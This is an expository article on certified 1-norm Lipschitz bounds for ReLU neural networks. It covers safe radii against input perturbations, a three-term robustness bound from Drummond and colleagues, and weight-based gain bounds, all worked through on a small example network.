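# Certified 1-norm bounds on how much a neural network's output can change

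## Input changes, the 1-norm and what a certificate promises

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, the input may be the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the output a score for each kind of object the image might show. Training adjusts the function's weights until its outputs fit a set of examples. Ordinary training doesn't explicitly limit how fast the outputs change as the input moves away from those examples.

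Changes to the input that are too small for a person to see or hear can flip the answer of many trained networks. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) trace this discovery to two groups. Biggio and colleagues searched for such changes by solving a minimisation problem, and used them to evade support vector machines and neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. They also bounded how much a network's layers could enlarge a change, and the bounds were very large.

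A certified bound is a proven limit on how much a neural network's output can change when its input changes. For every input in a stated set, it gives a number that the change in the output cannot exceed, as long as the change in the input stays within a perturbation budget, ε. A 1-norm bound measures each change by adding up the absolute changes in the individual input or output values.

### Layered networks, activation patterns and Jacobians

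A layered network alternates between two steps. It first multiplies the current list of numbers by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants, the biases. It then applies a fixed function, the activation, to each entry. The most common activation is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry that passes through a ReLU is a hidden unit. The unit is on if the number entering it is positive and off if it is negative. The last layer usually has no activation.

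One network is small enough to work out by hand and still shows most of what matters. It has two inputs, two hidden units, two outputs and no biases:

f(x) = V·ReLU(Wx), where W has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), and V has the rows (1, −2) and (0, 1).

Written out, its two outputs are

f_1(x) = ReLU(2x_1) − 2·ReLU(x_1 + x_2),
f_2(x) = ReLU(x_1 + x_2).

At the input x = (1, 1) both hidden units receive the value 2, so both are on, and the outputs are (−2, 2).

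The activation pattern at a given input is the list of which units are on and which are off. As long as the pattern stays the same, every ReLU multiplies its input by either one or zero, so the network is a linear function plus a constant. Near (1, 1), the example network reduces to f_1 = −2x_2 and f_2 = x_1 + x_2. Its Jacobian there, the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, has the rows (0, −2) and (1, 1). At (1, −2), the second unit is off, the outputs reduce to f_1 = 2x_1 and f_2 = 0, and the Jacobian has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 0).

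In *LipBaB*, Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan (2021) write the Jacobian of a ReLU network with any number of layers as the product of its weight matrices, with a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros between each neighbouring pair. These ones and zeros are the activation pattern. The network is therefore piecewise linear. Its input space is divided into regions, and the Jacobian is constant within each region and changes abruptly at the borders.

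### Three ways to measure a change

A norm condenses a list of changes into one number. For a vector x with n entries, three norms are in common use:

- the 1-norm, ‖x‖_1, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries;
- the 2-norm, ‖x‖_2, is the square root of the sum of their squares, the ordinary length;
- the ∞-norm, ‖x‖_∞, is the largest absolute value among them.

For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, n = 784. If one pixel changes by 1, all three norms of the change equal 1. If every pixel changes by 1/784, the 1-norm is still 1, but the 2-norm is 1/28 and the ∞-norm is 1/784. The 1-norm measures the total change, so one large change can have the same 1-norm as many small ones.

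The norms convert into each other at a price that depends on n:

‖x‖_2 ≤ ‖x‖_1 ≤ √n·‖x‖_2.

The left inequality holds because squaring the sum of absolute values gives the sum of the squares plus cross terms that are never negative. The right one is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality applied to the absolute values and a vector of ones. Neither bound can be improved, since changing a single entry gives equality on the left and changing every entry by the same absolute amount gives equality on the right. For the image, √n is 28, so converting a guarantee from one norm to the other can weaken it considerably.

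The 1-norm is the natural choice when the total change matters. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and an attacker may alter an image as long as the absolute changes to its pixels sum to at most 5. The attacker could rewrite any five pixels completely or spread a faint change over the whole image. A limit in the ∞-norm would suit a different threat, in which each pixel may change only a little but any number of pixels may change.

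Differential privacy also uses the 1-norm, but to measure changes in the output. A data holder wants to publish numbers computed from personal records while revealing little about any one person. The Laplace mechanism adds independent random noise to each number, with a probability density proportional to exp(−|z|/b). The required b depends on the ℓ1 sensitivity Δ, the largest 1-norm change in the whole list of numbers that changing one person's record can cause. Because the noise terms are independent, their densities multiply and the absolute changes add up in the exponent. Changing one person's record therefore changes the probability density of any published result by a factor of at most exp(Δ/b). To keep that factor within e^η, for a chosen privacy level η, the data holder sets b = Δ/η. If a network computes the numbers, a proven 1-norm bound on its output change can be used as Δ.

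### The gain of a matrix and of a network

The 1-norm gain of a function f is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖_1 ≤ L·‖x − x′‖_1

holds for all the inputs x and x′ under consideration. Mathematicians call it the Lipschitz constant in the 1-norm. If x and x′ may be any inputs at all, the gain is global. If both must lie in a stated region, it is local. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, define the local gain as the supremum of the ratio of output change to input change over all pairs in an open set, and they allow a different norm for each of the two changes. A local gain can never exceed the global one, because it is a supremum over fewer pairs.

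The gain of a linear map x ↦ Ax in the 1-norm is the matrix 1-norm ‖A‖_1, which is the largest column sum of absolute entries in A. Ax is a sum of the columns of A weighted by the entries of x, so ‖Ax‖_1 is at most ‖A‖_1 ‖x‖_1. An input change reaches this limit if it changes only the coordinate that multiplies the column with the largest sum. In the example network, the columns of W are (2, 1) and (0, 1), with sums 3 and 1, so ‖W‖_1 = 3. For the ∞-norm, the gain is the largest row sum of absolute entries. For the 2-norm, it is the largest singular value, which takes more work to compute than a row or column sum.

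The straight line from x to x′ crosses a finite number of a ReLU network's linear regions. Inside each region the output changes by the Jacobian times the step, so the 1-norm of that change is at most the matrix 1-norm of the Jacobian times the 1-norm of the step. The steps all point the same way, so their 1-norms add up to ‖x − x′‖_1, and the total output change is at most the largest Jacobian norm along the line times ‖x − x′‖_1. Inside the region with the largest Jacobian norm, a small move along the coordinate whose Jacobian column has the largest 1-norm attains the bound. The gain is therefore the largest matrix 1-norm among the Jacobians. For a local gain, the whole line must also stay in the stated region, which it does if that region is convex, such as a box or a ball.

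The Jacobian does not exist on the border between two regions. Jordan and Dimakis replace it there with Clarke's generalized Jacobian, the set of all weighted averages of the Jacobians arbitrarily close to that point. The norm of an average never exceeds the largest norm among the matrices being averaged, so, as Bhowmick and colleagues point out, we can ignore the borders when computing the gain. Software can still compute the wrong slope there. For example, Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function, whose slope is 1 everywhere, as 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). PyTorch sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, so its chain rule returns a slope of 2 at x = 0. Jordan and Dimakis also prove that the set of network weights that allow this error has measure zero.

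Near (1, 1), the column sums of the example's Jacobian are 1 and 3, so the local gain is 3. Where the first unit is on and the second is off, the local gain is 2. The global gain is also 3, because no other pattern of on and off units gives a local gain above 3 (see the check in "Bounds over a region, exact computation and its cost").

A bound on the 2-norm gain also gives a bound on the 1-norm gain, but converting between the norms makes it looser. With m outputs, the 1-norm gain is at most √m times the 2-norm gain. The example network has a 2-norm gain of √10 ≈ 3.16, so its 1-norm gain is at most √2 × √10 = √20 ≈ 4.47, which is about 50% larger than the true value of 3.

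### From an output bound to a safe decision

A classifier picks the output with the highest score. Its margin at an input x is the difference between the highest score and the runner-up. Suppose that class i wins at x, and that someone adds a change δ to the input. For any other class j, the difference f_i − f_j changes by at most the absolute change of f_i plus the absolute change of f_j. These are two of the terms in the 1-norm of the output change, so their sum cannot exceed that norm, which in turn is at most L·‖δ‖_1. The decision cannot flip as long as

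‖δ‖_1 < margin / L.

The right-hand side is a safe radius. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* proves the rule for every p-norm, and *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* (Abduweili and Liu, 2024) applies it to robot perception networks.

*Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) gives the general form of the condition. A margin greater than 2^((p−1)/p)·L·ε, with L measured in the p-norm, is sufficient to guarantee that the prediction stays the same. The factor 2^((p−1)/p) is 1 for the 1-norm, √2 for the 2-norm and 2 for the ∞-norm. An ∞-norm bound allows the top score to fall by L·ε while the runner-up rises by L·ε, whereas a 1-norm bound limits the two changes to a total of L·ε.

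At (1, 1) the example network gives the outputs (−2, 2), so the second class wins with a margin of 4. Dividing this margin by the gain, 3, gives a safe radius of 4/3, so no total input change below 4/3 can alter the decision.

No method could certify a larger safe radius at (1, 1), because the certified radius of 4/3 equals the true 1-norm distance to the decision boundary. Near (1, 1) the difference f_2 − f_1 equals x_1 + 3x_2, so lowering x_2 is the fastest way to shrink it. Lowering x_2 by 4/3 brings the input to (1, −1/3), where both outputs equal 2/3, and the certificate rules out any closer tie. This change raises the first output by 8/3 and lowers the second by 4/3. The total of 4 equals the gain of 3 times the distance of 4/3, so both inequalities in the derivation hold with equality.

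Brau and colleagues count a change equal to the radius as safe, whereas Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, require the change to be strictly smaller. The strict version is correct, because the example network's top outputs tie when the change is exactly 4/3.

The same calculation in the other norms comes out less well:

| Norm | Global gain | Factor | Certified radius at (1, 1) | True distance to a tie |
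|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 3 | 1 | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 | 4/3 ≈ 1.33 |
| 2-norm | √10 ≈ 3.16 | √2 | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| ∞-norm | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Radii in different norms describe differently shaped neighbourhoods, so each certified radius is comparable only with the true distance in its own row. The 1-norm's advantage is partly luck, because the 1-norm gain is 3 both near (1, 1) and globally. The global ∞-norm gain of 4 comes from a region where only the second unit is on. In the region around (1, 1) the ∞-norm gain is 2, which would give a certified radius of 1, equal to the true distance.

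A local gain can certify a larger radius than the global gain in the 1-norm too. At (1, −2) the outputs are (2, 0), so the first class wins by 2 and the global gain certifies a radius of 2/3. Every input at a total distance below 1 from this point keeps the first unit on and the second off. The gain in that neighbourhood is 2, which certifies a radius of 2/2 = 1. Both outputs are zero at (0, −2), which is exactly 1 away, so the certified radius again equals the true distance. Using the local gain is valid only because the neighbourhood where it is proved contains every change that the certificate covers.

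The margin rule can also certify a smaller radius than necessary, because the 1-norm counts changes in scores that don't affect the decision. If the example network gets a third output, ReLU(x_1 + x_2) − 100, this score is always 100 below the second and can never be the largest, so the true distance at (1, 1) remains 4/3. But the gain rises from 3 to 4, and the certified radius drops to 1. Bounding the difference between the two leading scores directly avoids this problem.

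### Certified bounds and estimates

The gain is at least as large as the ratio of output change to input change for any pair of inputs, so testing pairs gives lower bounds on the gain. In the example network, starting from (1, 1), a move to (2, 1) gives a ratio of 1, a move to (2, 2) gives 2, and a move to (1, 0) gives 3. A tester who stopped after the first two moves would put the gain at 2 and the safe radius at 4/2 = 2. That radius is too large, because at (1, −1/2), which is 1.5 away, the outputs are (1, 1/2) and the first class has the larger output. The same mistake in a Laplace mechanism would set the noise scale to two thirds of what the privacy guarantee requires.

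An attack is a deliberate search for a harmful input change. It is a cleverer way of trying out inputs, but it has the same limit. If it finds a large output change, the worst case is at least that large, but if it finds nothing, a better search may still succeed. Abuduweili and Liu note that the bounds reverse for the safe radius, where a successful attack gives an upper bound and a proof gives a lower one. Brau and colleagues describe a long series of defences that looked effective against known attacks but failed against stronger or just better-tuned ones.

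A certificate needs an upper bound on the gain. If the true gain is 3 but the proven upper bound is 4, the rule gives a radius of 1 instead of 4/3. The smaller radius is safe but more cautious than necessary. Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, use the term "certified bounds" for upper bounds that are computable and sharp, since a bound that is far too large leaves almost no radius to certify.

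A published method's description does not always make clear whether it meets this standard. CLEVER samples the norms of gradients and uses extreme value theory to estimate the largest one. Luo and colleagues say that its result is not a formal certificate, and Bhowmick and colleagues class it as a heuristic. They disagree about SeqLip, a method of Virmaux and Scaman, which Bhowmick and colleagues also call a heuristic but Luo and colleagues credit with certified global bounds. Pintore and Després's account of the method explains the disagreement. The formula behind SeqLip is a proven upper bound, but computing it exactly requires a search whose running time grows exponentially with the number of units in a layer, so Virmaux and Scaman approximate it. An approximate search can miss the maximum, so the resulting number may lie below the true gain.

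Once a gain has been proven, certifying an input takes little computation. One evaluation of the network gives the margin, and one division gives the radius. The certificate guarantees only that the predicted class stays the same throughout the neighbourhood, so a network that is wrong at x stays wrong in the same way. Evaluations therefore often report certified robust accuracy, which Brau and colleagues define as the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which ε is a certified radius. A network without a certificate may still resist every possible attack of the allowed size, although nobody can prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because its distance to the boundary has a simple formula, but its margins may be so small that the certificates are of little use.

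Under a gain bound, the permitted output change shrinks to zero as the two inputs approach each other. *Convex neural network synthesis for robustness in the 1-norm* (Drummond, Guiver and Turner, 2024) uses a more general bound, which adds a constant and a quadratic term to the linear term.

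## A definition of robustness with three numbers

Drummond and colleagues first choose which pairs of inputs to compare. They then bound the change in the output over all those pairs by a sum of three terms.

### The allowed pairs of inputs

Definition 1 takes two non-negative numbers, ε_{u,1} and ε_{u,2}, and collects every pair of inputs (u1, u2) for which

‖u1 − u2‖_1 ≤ ε_{u,1} and ‖u1 − u2‖_2² ≤ ε_{u,2}.

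This set is called U. The two numbers form the perturbation budget. Since ε_{u,2} limits the squared 2-norm of the change, a value of 0.01 allows a change with a 2-norm of up to 0.1.

The two limits rule out different changes. Changing five pixels by 1 each satisfies a 1-norm limit of 5, but the squared 2-norm of that change is also 5, so a squared 2-norm limit of ε_{u,2} = 1 rules it out. Both limits allow an attacker to change 25 pixels by 0.2 each, because the absolute changes sum to 5 and their squares sum to 1. One limit can also make the other redundant. The 2-norm never exceeds the 1-norm, so the 2-norm limit has no effect if ε_{u,2} is at least ε_{u,1}². With n inputs, the 1-norm limit has no effect if ε_{u,1} is at least √(n·ε_{u,2}).

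U restricts how far apart the two inputs are, but not where they lie. A bound over U therefore holds around every input, including inputs that look nothing like the training data. For the same reason, a small budget does not lower the gain. We can cut the straight line between any two inputs into steps short enough for the budget. If a gain L limits the output change on every step, it also limits the total change, so a gain proven over U is a global gain. To benefit from a smaller local gain, we would have to restrict the inputs to a region.

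### The bound and its special cases

Definition 2 calls a network g robust if there are non-negative numbers γ, γ_{u,1} and γ_{u,2} such that

‖g(u1) − g(u2)‖_1 ≤ γ + γ_{u,1}‖u1 − u2‖_1 + γ_{u,2}‖u1 − u2‖_2²

for every pair in U. The offset γ is an amount of output change that the bound allows regardless of how close the inputs are. The linear coefficient γ_{u,1} adds an allowance in proportion to the total input change, and the quadratic coefficient γ_{u,2} adds one in proportion to its squared length.

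Almost every network satisfies the definition as written. Every layered ReLU network has a finite 1-norm gain L, so it satisfies the bound with γ_{u,1} = L and the other two numbers at zero, even if L is in the millions. Whether a network is robust therefore depends on the sizes of the three numbers, considered together with the budget.

If both coefficients are zero, γ caps the output change within the budget. For the example network, under the 1-norm limit alone, the smallest valid cap is 3·ε_{u,1}, because the network's gain is 3 and some pairs of inputs at any given distance attain it. The Laplace mechanism requires only such a cap, so if changing one person's record moves the network's input by a total of at most ε_{u,1}, γ can serve directly as the sensitivity Δ.

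If γ and γ_{u,2} are zero, the bound is an ordinary gain bound and γ_{u,1} is an upper bound on the 1-norm gain.

The quadratic term helps only when the offset γ is positive. If γ and γ_{u,1} are both zero, we can divide the line between two inputs at a 2-norm distance d into N equal steps. Each step changes the output by at most γ_{u,2}(d/N)², so the total change is at most γ_{u,2}d²/N. Since N can be arbitrarily large, the output cannot change, and the network must be constant. If γ_{u,1} is positive, the same argument removes the quadratic term from the bound and leaves the linear one. So whenever γ = 0, γ_{u,1} must be at least the true gain, whatever γ_{u,2} is.

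### How an offset and a quadratic term imitate a gain

Let d be the 2-norm of the input change, and let L be a gain from the 2-norm of the input to the 1-norm of the output, so that the output changes by at most L·d. For any c above 0, a square cannot be negative:

(√c − L·d/(2√c))² ≥ 0.

Multiplying out gives c − L·d + L²d²/(4c) ≥ 0, and therefore

L·d ≤ c + L²d²/(4c).

The two sides are equal when the square is zero, at d = 2c/L. A network with gain L thus satisfies Definition 2 for every positive c, with γ = c, γ_{u,1} = 0 and γ_{u,2} = L²/(4c).

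With L = 3 and c = 1.5, the quadratic coefficient is 9/6 = 1.5, and the inequality becomes 3d ≤ 1.5 + 1.5d²:

| Input change d | Gain bound 3d | Offset and quadratic term | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | – |
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.515 | 5.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.875 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 7.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 30 | 151.5 | 5.05 |

The curve touches the straight line at d = 1 and lies above it everywhere else. A smaller offset c moves the point of contact towards zero but makes the curve steeper. With c = 0.15, the curve touches the line at d = 0.1 and the quadratic coefficient rises to 15, so the bound at d = 1 is 15.15 instead of 3.

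The settings of a computation usually determine c implicitly. Drummond and colleagues obtain their three numbers from a semidefinite programme that minimises the sum w_0γ + w_1γ_{u,1} + w_2γ_{u,2}, with user-chosen weights. Among the combinations derived above, where γ_{u,1} = 0, the sum is smallest at c = (L/2)·√(w_2/w_0). The point of contact is then d = √(w_2/w_0), which does not depend on the gain. Equal weights therefore make the bound tightest for an input change of length 1. A change of that size can turn one pixel from black to white if brightness runs from 0 to 1, but is invisible if brightness runs from 0 to 255.

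### What an offset costs

With γ above 0, the bound does not shrink to zero as the perturbation does. It can therefore miss very steep behaviour over short distances. Consider the one-input network

h(t) = 1000·ReLU(t) − 1000·ReLU(t − 0.0015).

The output of h is 0 for negative t, rises to 1.5 as t goes from 0 to 0.0015, and stays there. The output never changes by more than 1.5, so γ = 1.5 is a valid cap for any budget, with both coefficients set to zero. A constant network satisfies the same bound, even though the gain of h is 1000.

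The γ term also limits which decisions we can certify. By the margin rule, the predicted class cannot change as long as the right-hand side of the three-number bound stays below the margin. If the margin is no larger than γ, this condition fails even for a perturbation of size zero, so the input gets no certificate. Under a gain bound, every input with a positive margin has a positive safe radius.

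In the example network, the gain from the 2-norm to the 1-norm is 3√2 ≈ 4.24. The network reaches this gain where only the second hidden unit is on and both inputs move by the same amount. An offset of 1.5 then requires a quadratic coefficient of 18/6 = 3. At (1, 1), where the margin is 4, the condition 1.5 + 3d² < 4 certifies a 2-norm radius of 0.91, slightly less than the 0.94 that the gain certifies. At (1, 0), the outputs are (0, 1) and the margin is 1. The gain still certifies a radius of 0.24, but the bound with the offset certifies nothing. Setting the offset to half the margin recovers the gain's radius exactly, but the margin differs from point to point, so no single offset recovers it everywhere.

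An offset also has no meaning without its budget. A cap of γ = 3 describes the example network if the 1-norm budget is 1, but with a budget of 100 it would describe a network whose output hardly responds to large changes.

Drummond and colleagues give a numerical example with a model predictive controller, which repeatedly solves an optimisation problem to plan a short sequence of control actions and then carries out the first one. They set both coefficients to zero and report γ = 1,751 for the controller and γ = 560 for a network designed to imitate it more robustly. Neither number can be converted into a rate of change, because they don't give values for ε_{u,1} and ε_{u,2}. If both numbers come from the same budget, though, the network's certified cap is about two thirds lower than the controller's.

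The reported bound of 1,751 for the controller is almost nine times as large as the bound implied by the controller's own limits. Each planned action lies between −10 and 10, so it can change by at most 20. The total change over the ten-step planning horizon is therefore at most 200, however far apart the inputs are.

### A squared norm in the preprint

Two versions of the paper are in circulation, and they define the budget differently. In the preprint, Drummond and colleagues square the 1-norm in Definition 1, so that the limit reads ‖u1 − u2‖_1² ≤ ε_{u,1}. Lemma 5, which brings the budget into the proof, uses the norm without the square. It relies on the inequality

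T·(ε_{u,1} − ‖u1 − u2‖_1) ≥ 0,

where T is a multiplier, a non-negative unknown that weights this inequality when the proof adds several of them together. In the version published in the conference proceedings, Drummond and colleagues leave out the square in Definition 1 as well, so the definition and the lemma agree.

The difference matters for budgets below 1. With ε_{u,1} = 0.01, the preprint's definition allows total input changes up to 0.1, but the lemma holds only up to 0.01, so a certificate that relies on the lemma would not cover most of the changes the definition allows. Above 1 the difference is harmless, because the lemma covers more than the definition requires. With ε_{u,1} = 4, the definition allows total changes up to 2 and the lemma holds up to 4.

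Anyone who uses a reported γ should therefore check both the text and the code that produced it to see whether the accompanying ε_{u,1} is a 1-norm or the square of one. The unsquared reading is the safe one because it matches the proof. The 2-norm limit is squared in both the definition and the lemma.

### Earlier bounds between two different networks

The constant term comes from a different problem, in which the two outputs belong to two different functions. Li, Drummond and Duncan (2020), in *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks*, wanted to know how much a network's output changes when engineers shrink the network to fit on a small device. Quantising a network stores its weights with fewer digits, and pruning sets the less important weights to zero. For an original network f_1 and its reduced version f_2, they look for four non-negative numbers such that

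‖f_1(x_1) − f_2(x_2)‖_2² ≤ γ + γ_{x_1}‖x_1‖_2² + γ_{x_2}‖x_2‖_2² + γ_x‖x_1 − x_2‖_2²

for all inputs in a given set, such as a box.

The offset γ can be unavoidable here. If the two networks differ only by 0.5 in one output bias, their outputs differ by 0.5 at every input. When both inputs are zero, every term on the right except γ is zero, so γ must be at least 0.25.

Drummond, Turner and Duncan (2021), in *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees*, used a shorter form to construct a smaller network g that approximates a larger network f. Their bound is ‖f(x) − g(x)‖_2² < γ_x‖x‖_2² + γ for every input x in a box. Drummond, Duncan and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks*, bound the squared difference between the control actions of a neural network and a model predictive controller in the same way. They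 note that γ = 0 is possible if both controllers keep the system at rest at the origin, since their actions should agree there.

Li and colleagues point out that their method can also compare a network with itself, which bounds how much its output changes when its input changes. The left-hand side is then zero whenever the two inputs are equal, and nothing in the problem requires γ to be positive. The 2024 definition also compares a network with itself but keeps the offset γ. Drummond and colleagues do not explain why, though the resemblance suggests that they carried the form over from the earlier work.

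The quadratic term has a different meaning in the 2024 bound than in the earlier ones. In the earlier bounds, both sides contain squares. If every number except γ_x is zero, taking square roots gives ‖f(x_1) − f(x_2)‖_2 ≤ √γ_x·‖x_1 − x_2‖_2, which is an ordinary 2-norm gain. The 2024 bound has an unsquared 1-norm on the left, which makes redesigning a network a convex problem. The input difference on the right is still squared, so the quadratic term no longer expresses a gain without an offset.

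### The γ of robust control

In robust control, γ usually denotes a different quantity, a bound on a gain, ‖y‖ ≤ γ‖w‖, where w is a disturbance signal, y is the system's response, and the norms measure each signal over its whole duration. Halving that γ halves the bound on the response to every disturbance, however small. The nearest equivalent in Definition 2 is the linear coefficient γ_{u,1}. The three-number bound also compares two inputs, as the control theory of incremental stability does. Li and colleagues trace their comparison problem to that theory, which goes back to George Zames's work in 1966.

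The offset matters when a network is part of a feedback loop. Suppose two runs of the same loop have settled, and the network's inputs differ between the runs by a total of e. If the network has γ_{u,1} = 3 and no offset, its outputs differ by at most 3e. If the controlled system passes at most a fifth of this difference back to the network's input, then e ≤ 0.6e, so e = 0 and both runs settle in the same state. With an offset of 1.5, the inequality becomes e ≤ 0.2·(3e + 1.5) = 0.6e + 0.3, which shows only that e is at most 0.75.

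## Bounds computed from the weight matrices

The weight matrices alone are enough to compute a certified value for the gain, and so for the linear coefficient γ_{u,1}. These bounds require no data or optimisation software and hold for every input, but they can be many times larger than the true gain.

A network with ℓ hidden layers has ℓ + 1 weight matrices, which we can number W_0 to W_ℓ. In this notation, its Jacobian at an input x is

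W_ℓ D_ℓ(x) W_{ℓ−1} ⋯ D_1(x) W_0,

where the diagonal matrix D_r(x) now contains the slopes of any activation in hidden layer r, not just the ones and zeros of a ReLU. For tanh, the slopes can take any value above 0 and up to 1. The biases affect which slopes occur at which inputs, but they don't appear in the product.

Pintore and Després define K as the largest norm of this product over all diagonal matrices with entries between 0 and 1, whether or not any input produces those slopes. The gain is therefore at most K. In the example network, both equal 3. The norm is a convex function of each D_r, so it reaches its maximum at some combination of slopes that are all 0 or 1. The number of such combinations doubles with every hidden unit, so trying them all soon becomes infeasible. The methods below give upper bounds on K with far less computation.

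### The product of the norms, K*

The simplest bound multiplies the norms of the layers:

K* = ‖W_ℓ‖_1 · ‖W_{ℓ−1}‖_1 ⋯ ‖W_0‖_1.

The norm of a product of matrices is at most the product of their norms, and a diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1 has a norm of at most 1. These two facts imply K ≤ K*. Computing K* requires reading each weight once.

In the example network, W and V both have norm 3, so K* = 9, three times the true gain. A change of 1 in the first input changes the hidden units by a total of 3, with 2 in the first unit and 1 in the second. Only the second unit can pass on three times its own change. K* is computed as if the whole change of 3 occurred in the second unit, which never happens. The same mismatch can occur at every hidden layer, so the overestimate can grow exponentially with depth.

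The proof assumes that activations have slopes of at most 1. Luo and colleagues list the largest slopes of common activations: 1 for ReLU, tanh and softplus, 1/4 for the sigmoid, about 1.1 for Swish and about 1.13 for GELU. We can therefore divide K* by 4 for every sigmoid layer, but must multiply it by 1.13 for every GELU layer.

Many networks also have skip connections, which add a block's input to its output. If the function φ inside the block has a gain of at most L_φ, the whole block x + φ(x) has a gain of at most 1 + L_φ. For any network without loops, Luo and colleagues compute a bound by multiplying the gains of the modules along each route from input to output and adding up the products. They also multiply the bounds of successive blocks, which gives the same bound with less work, although they describe it as significantly tighter. For two blocks, (1 + L_1)(1 + L_2) = 1 + L_1 + L_2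 + L_1L_2, which is the sum over the four routes.

### Absolute values, K3

Let |A| be the matrix A with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Pintore and Després define

K3 = ‖ |W_ℓ| · |W_{ℓ−1}| ⋯ |W_0| ‖_1.

Each entry of the Jacobian is a sum over paths from one input to one output. Each path runs through one unit in each hidden layer and contributes the product of the weights and slopes along it. Replacing every weight by its absolute value and every slope by 1 cannot decrease the absolute value of the sum, which proves K ≤ K3.

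In the example network, the first input has three paths. It reaches the first output through the first hidden unit with a product of 2 · 1 = 2, and through the second hidden unit with a product of 1 · 2 = 2. It reaches the second output through the second hidden unit with a product of 1 · 1 = 1, for a total of 5. The second input has two paths with a total of 3. K3 is the larger total, 5.

Changing the signs of a matrix's entries has no effect on its 1-norm or its ∞-norm, since both are sums of absolute entries. This makes K3 at most K*, because

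‖ |W_ℓ| ⋯ |W_0| ‖_1 ≤ ‖ |W_ℓ| ‖_1 ⋯ ‖ |W_0| ‖_1 = ‖W_ℓ‖_1 ⋯ ‖W_0‖_1.

The argument fails for the 2-norm, which depends on the signs of the matrix entries. Pintore and Després give the matrix A with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1). Its columns are perpendicular, and its 2-norm is √2. Without the minus sign, both columns point in the same direction and the 2-norm rises to 2. In a network whose two weight matrices are both A, the 2-norm version of K* is √2 · √2 = 2, while the 2-norm of |A|·|A| is 4. K3 is still a valid bound in the 2-norm, but here it is twice as large as K*.

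K3 takes about as much computation as K*. To compute K3, we multiply a row of ones by |W_ℓ|, then by |W_{ℓ−1}|, and so on down to |W_0|. The result contains one column sum for each input, and K3 is the largest of them.

### Averaging over slopes, K1

When both hidden units in the example network are on, the first input affects the first output by +2 through one unit and by −2 through the other, so the two effects cancel. In K3 we take absolute values, so the effects add up to 4.

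Combettes and Pesquet found a bound that benefits from such cancellation, and Pintore and Després extend its proof from the 2-norm to all the norms considered here. Any slope d between 0 and 1 can be written as d = (1 + z)/2, with z between −1 and 1. With one hidden layer, the Jacobian becomes

V D W = ½(V W + V Z W),

where Z is the diagonal matrix of the z values and has a norm of at most 1. The first term is a fixed matrix, in which weights with opposite signs can cancel. The second depends on the input, so we bound it by the product of the norms. The result is

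K1 = ½(‖V W‖_1 + ‖V‖_1 ‖W‖_1).

In the example network, VW has rows (0, −2) and (1, 1) and norm 3, so K1 = (3 + 9)/2 = 6.

With more hidden layers, expanding the product gives a choice between 1 and z at each layer, and 2^ℓ terms in all. Wherever a term contains z, the product splits into separate blocks. Inside a block, the weight matrices multiply out with their signs. For two hidden layers,

K1 = ¼(‖W_2W_1W_0‖_1 + ‖W_2W_1‖_1‖W_0‖_1 + ‖W_2‖_1‖W_1W_0‖_1 + ‖W_2‖_1‖W_1‖_1‖W_0‖_1).

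The norm of each block is at most the product of the norms of the matrices in it, so every term is at most K*, and their average, K1, is too. Only one of the 2^ℓ terms always equals K*, so K1 can be much smaller than K* in a deep network.

The number of terms makes K1 look expensive. With 20 hidden layers there are about a million terms, but they contain only 231 different blocks. We can add them up layer by layer, starting from a_0 = 1 and setting

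a_t = Σ ‖W_{t−1} ⋯ W_s‖_1 · a_s, summed over s from 0 to t − 1.

K1 is then a_{ℓ+1}/2^ℓ. The main cost is multiplying out the blocks.

### Combining the two, K4

K4 uses the same expansion as K1, but takes absolute values of the blocks instead of multiplying their norms. With one hidden layer,

K4 = ½(‖V W‖_1 + ‖ |V|·|W| ‖_1),

and with two,

K4 = ¼(‖W_2W_1W_0‖_1 + ‖ |W_2W_1|·|W_0| ‖_1 + ‖ |W_2|·|W_1W_0| ‖_1 + ‖ |W_2|·|W_1|·|W_0| ‖_1).

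It is an upper bound on K because the diagonal entries of |Z| are at most 1, so dropping |Z| from a product of absolute-value matrices cannot make any entry of the product smaller. For the example network, K4 = (3 + 5)/2 = 4.

To prove K4 ≤ K1, we compare the two sums term by term. Each term of K4 is the norm of a product of blocks, with every block's entries replaced by their absolute values before multiplying. Taking absolute values doesn't change a block's norm, so the term is at most the product of the original blocks' norms, which is the matching term of K1.

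To prove K4 ≤ K3, we look inside the blocks. Each entry of |W_1W_0| is the absolute value of a sum. The corresponding entry of |W_1|·|W_0| is the sum of the absolute values, so it is at least as large. The same holds for longer blocks, and multiplying matrices without negative entries preserves the inequality. Every term of K4 is therefore at most K3, and so is the average. Since K1 and K3 are both at most K*, we have

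K ≤ K4 ≤ min(K1, K3) ≤ K*.

K1 is smaller than K3 when cancellation inside the blocks matters most, and larger when the main error comes from mismatched columns.

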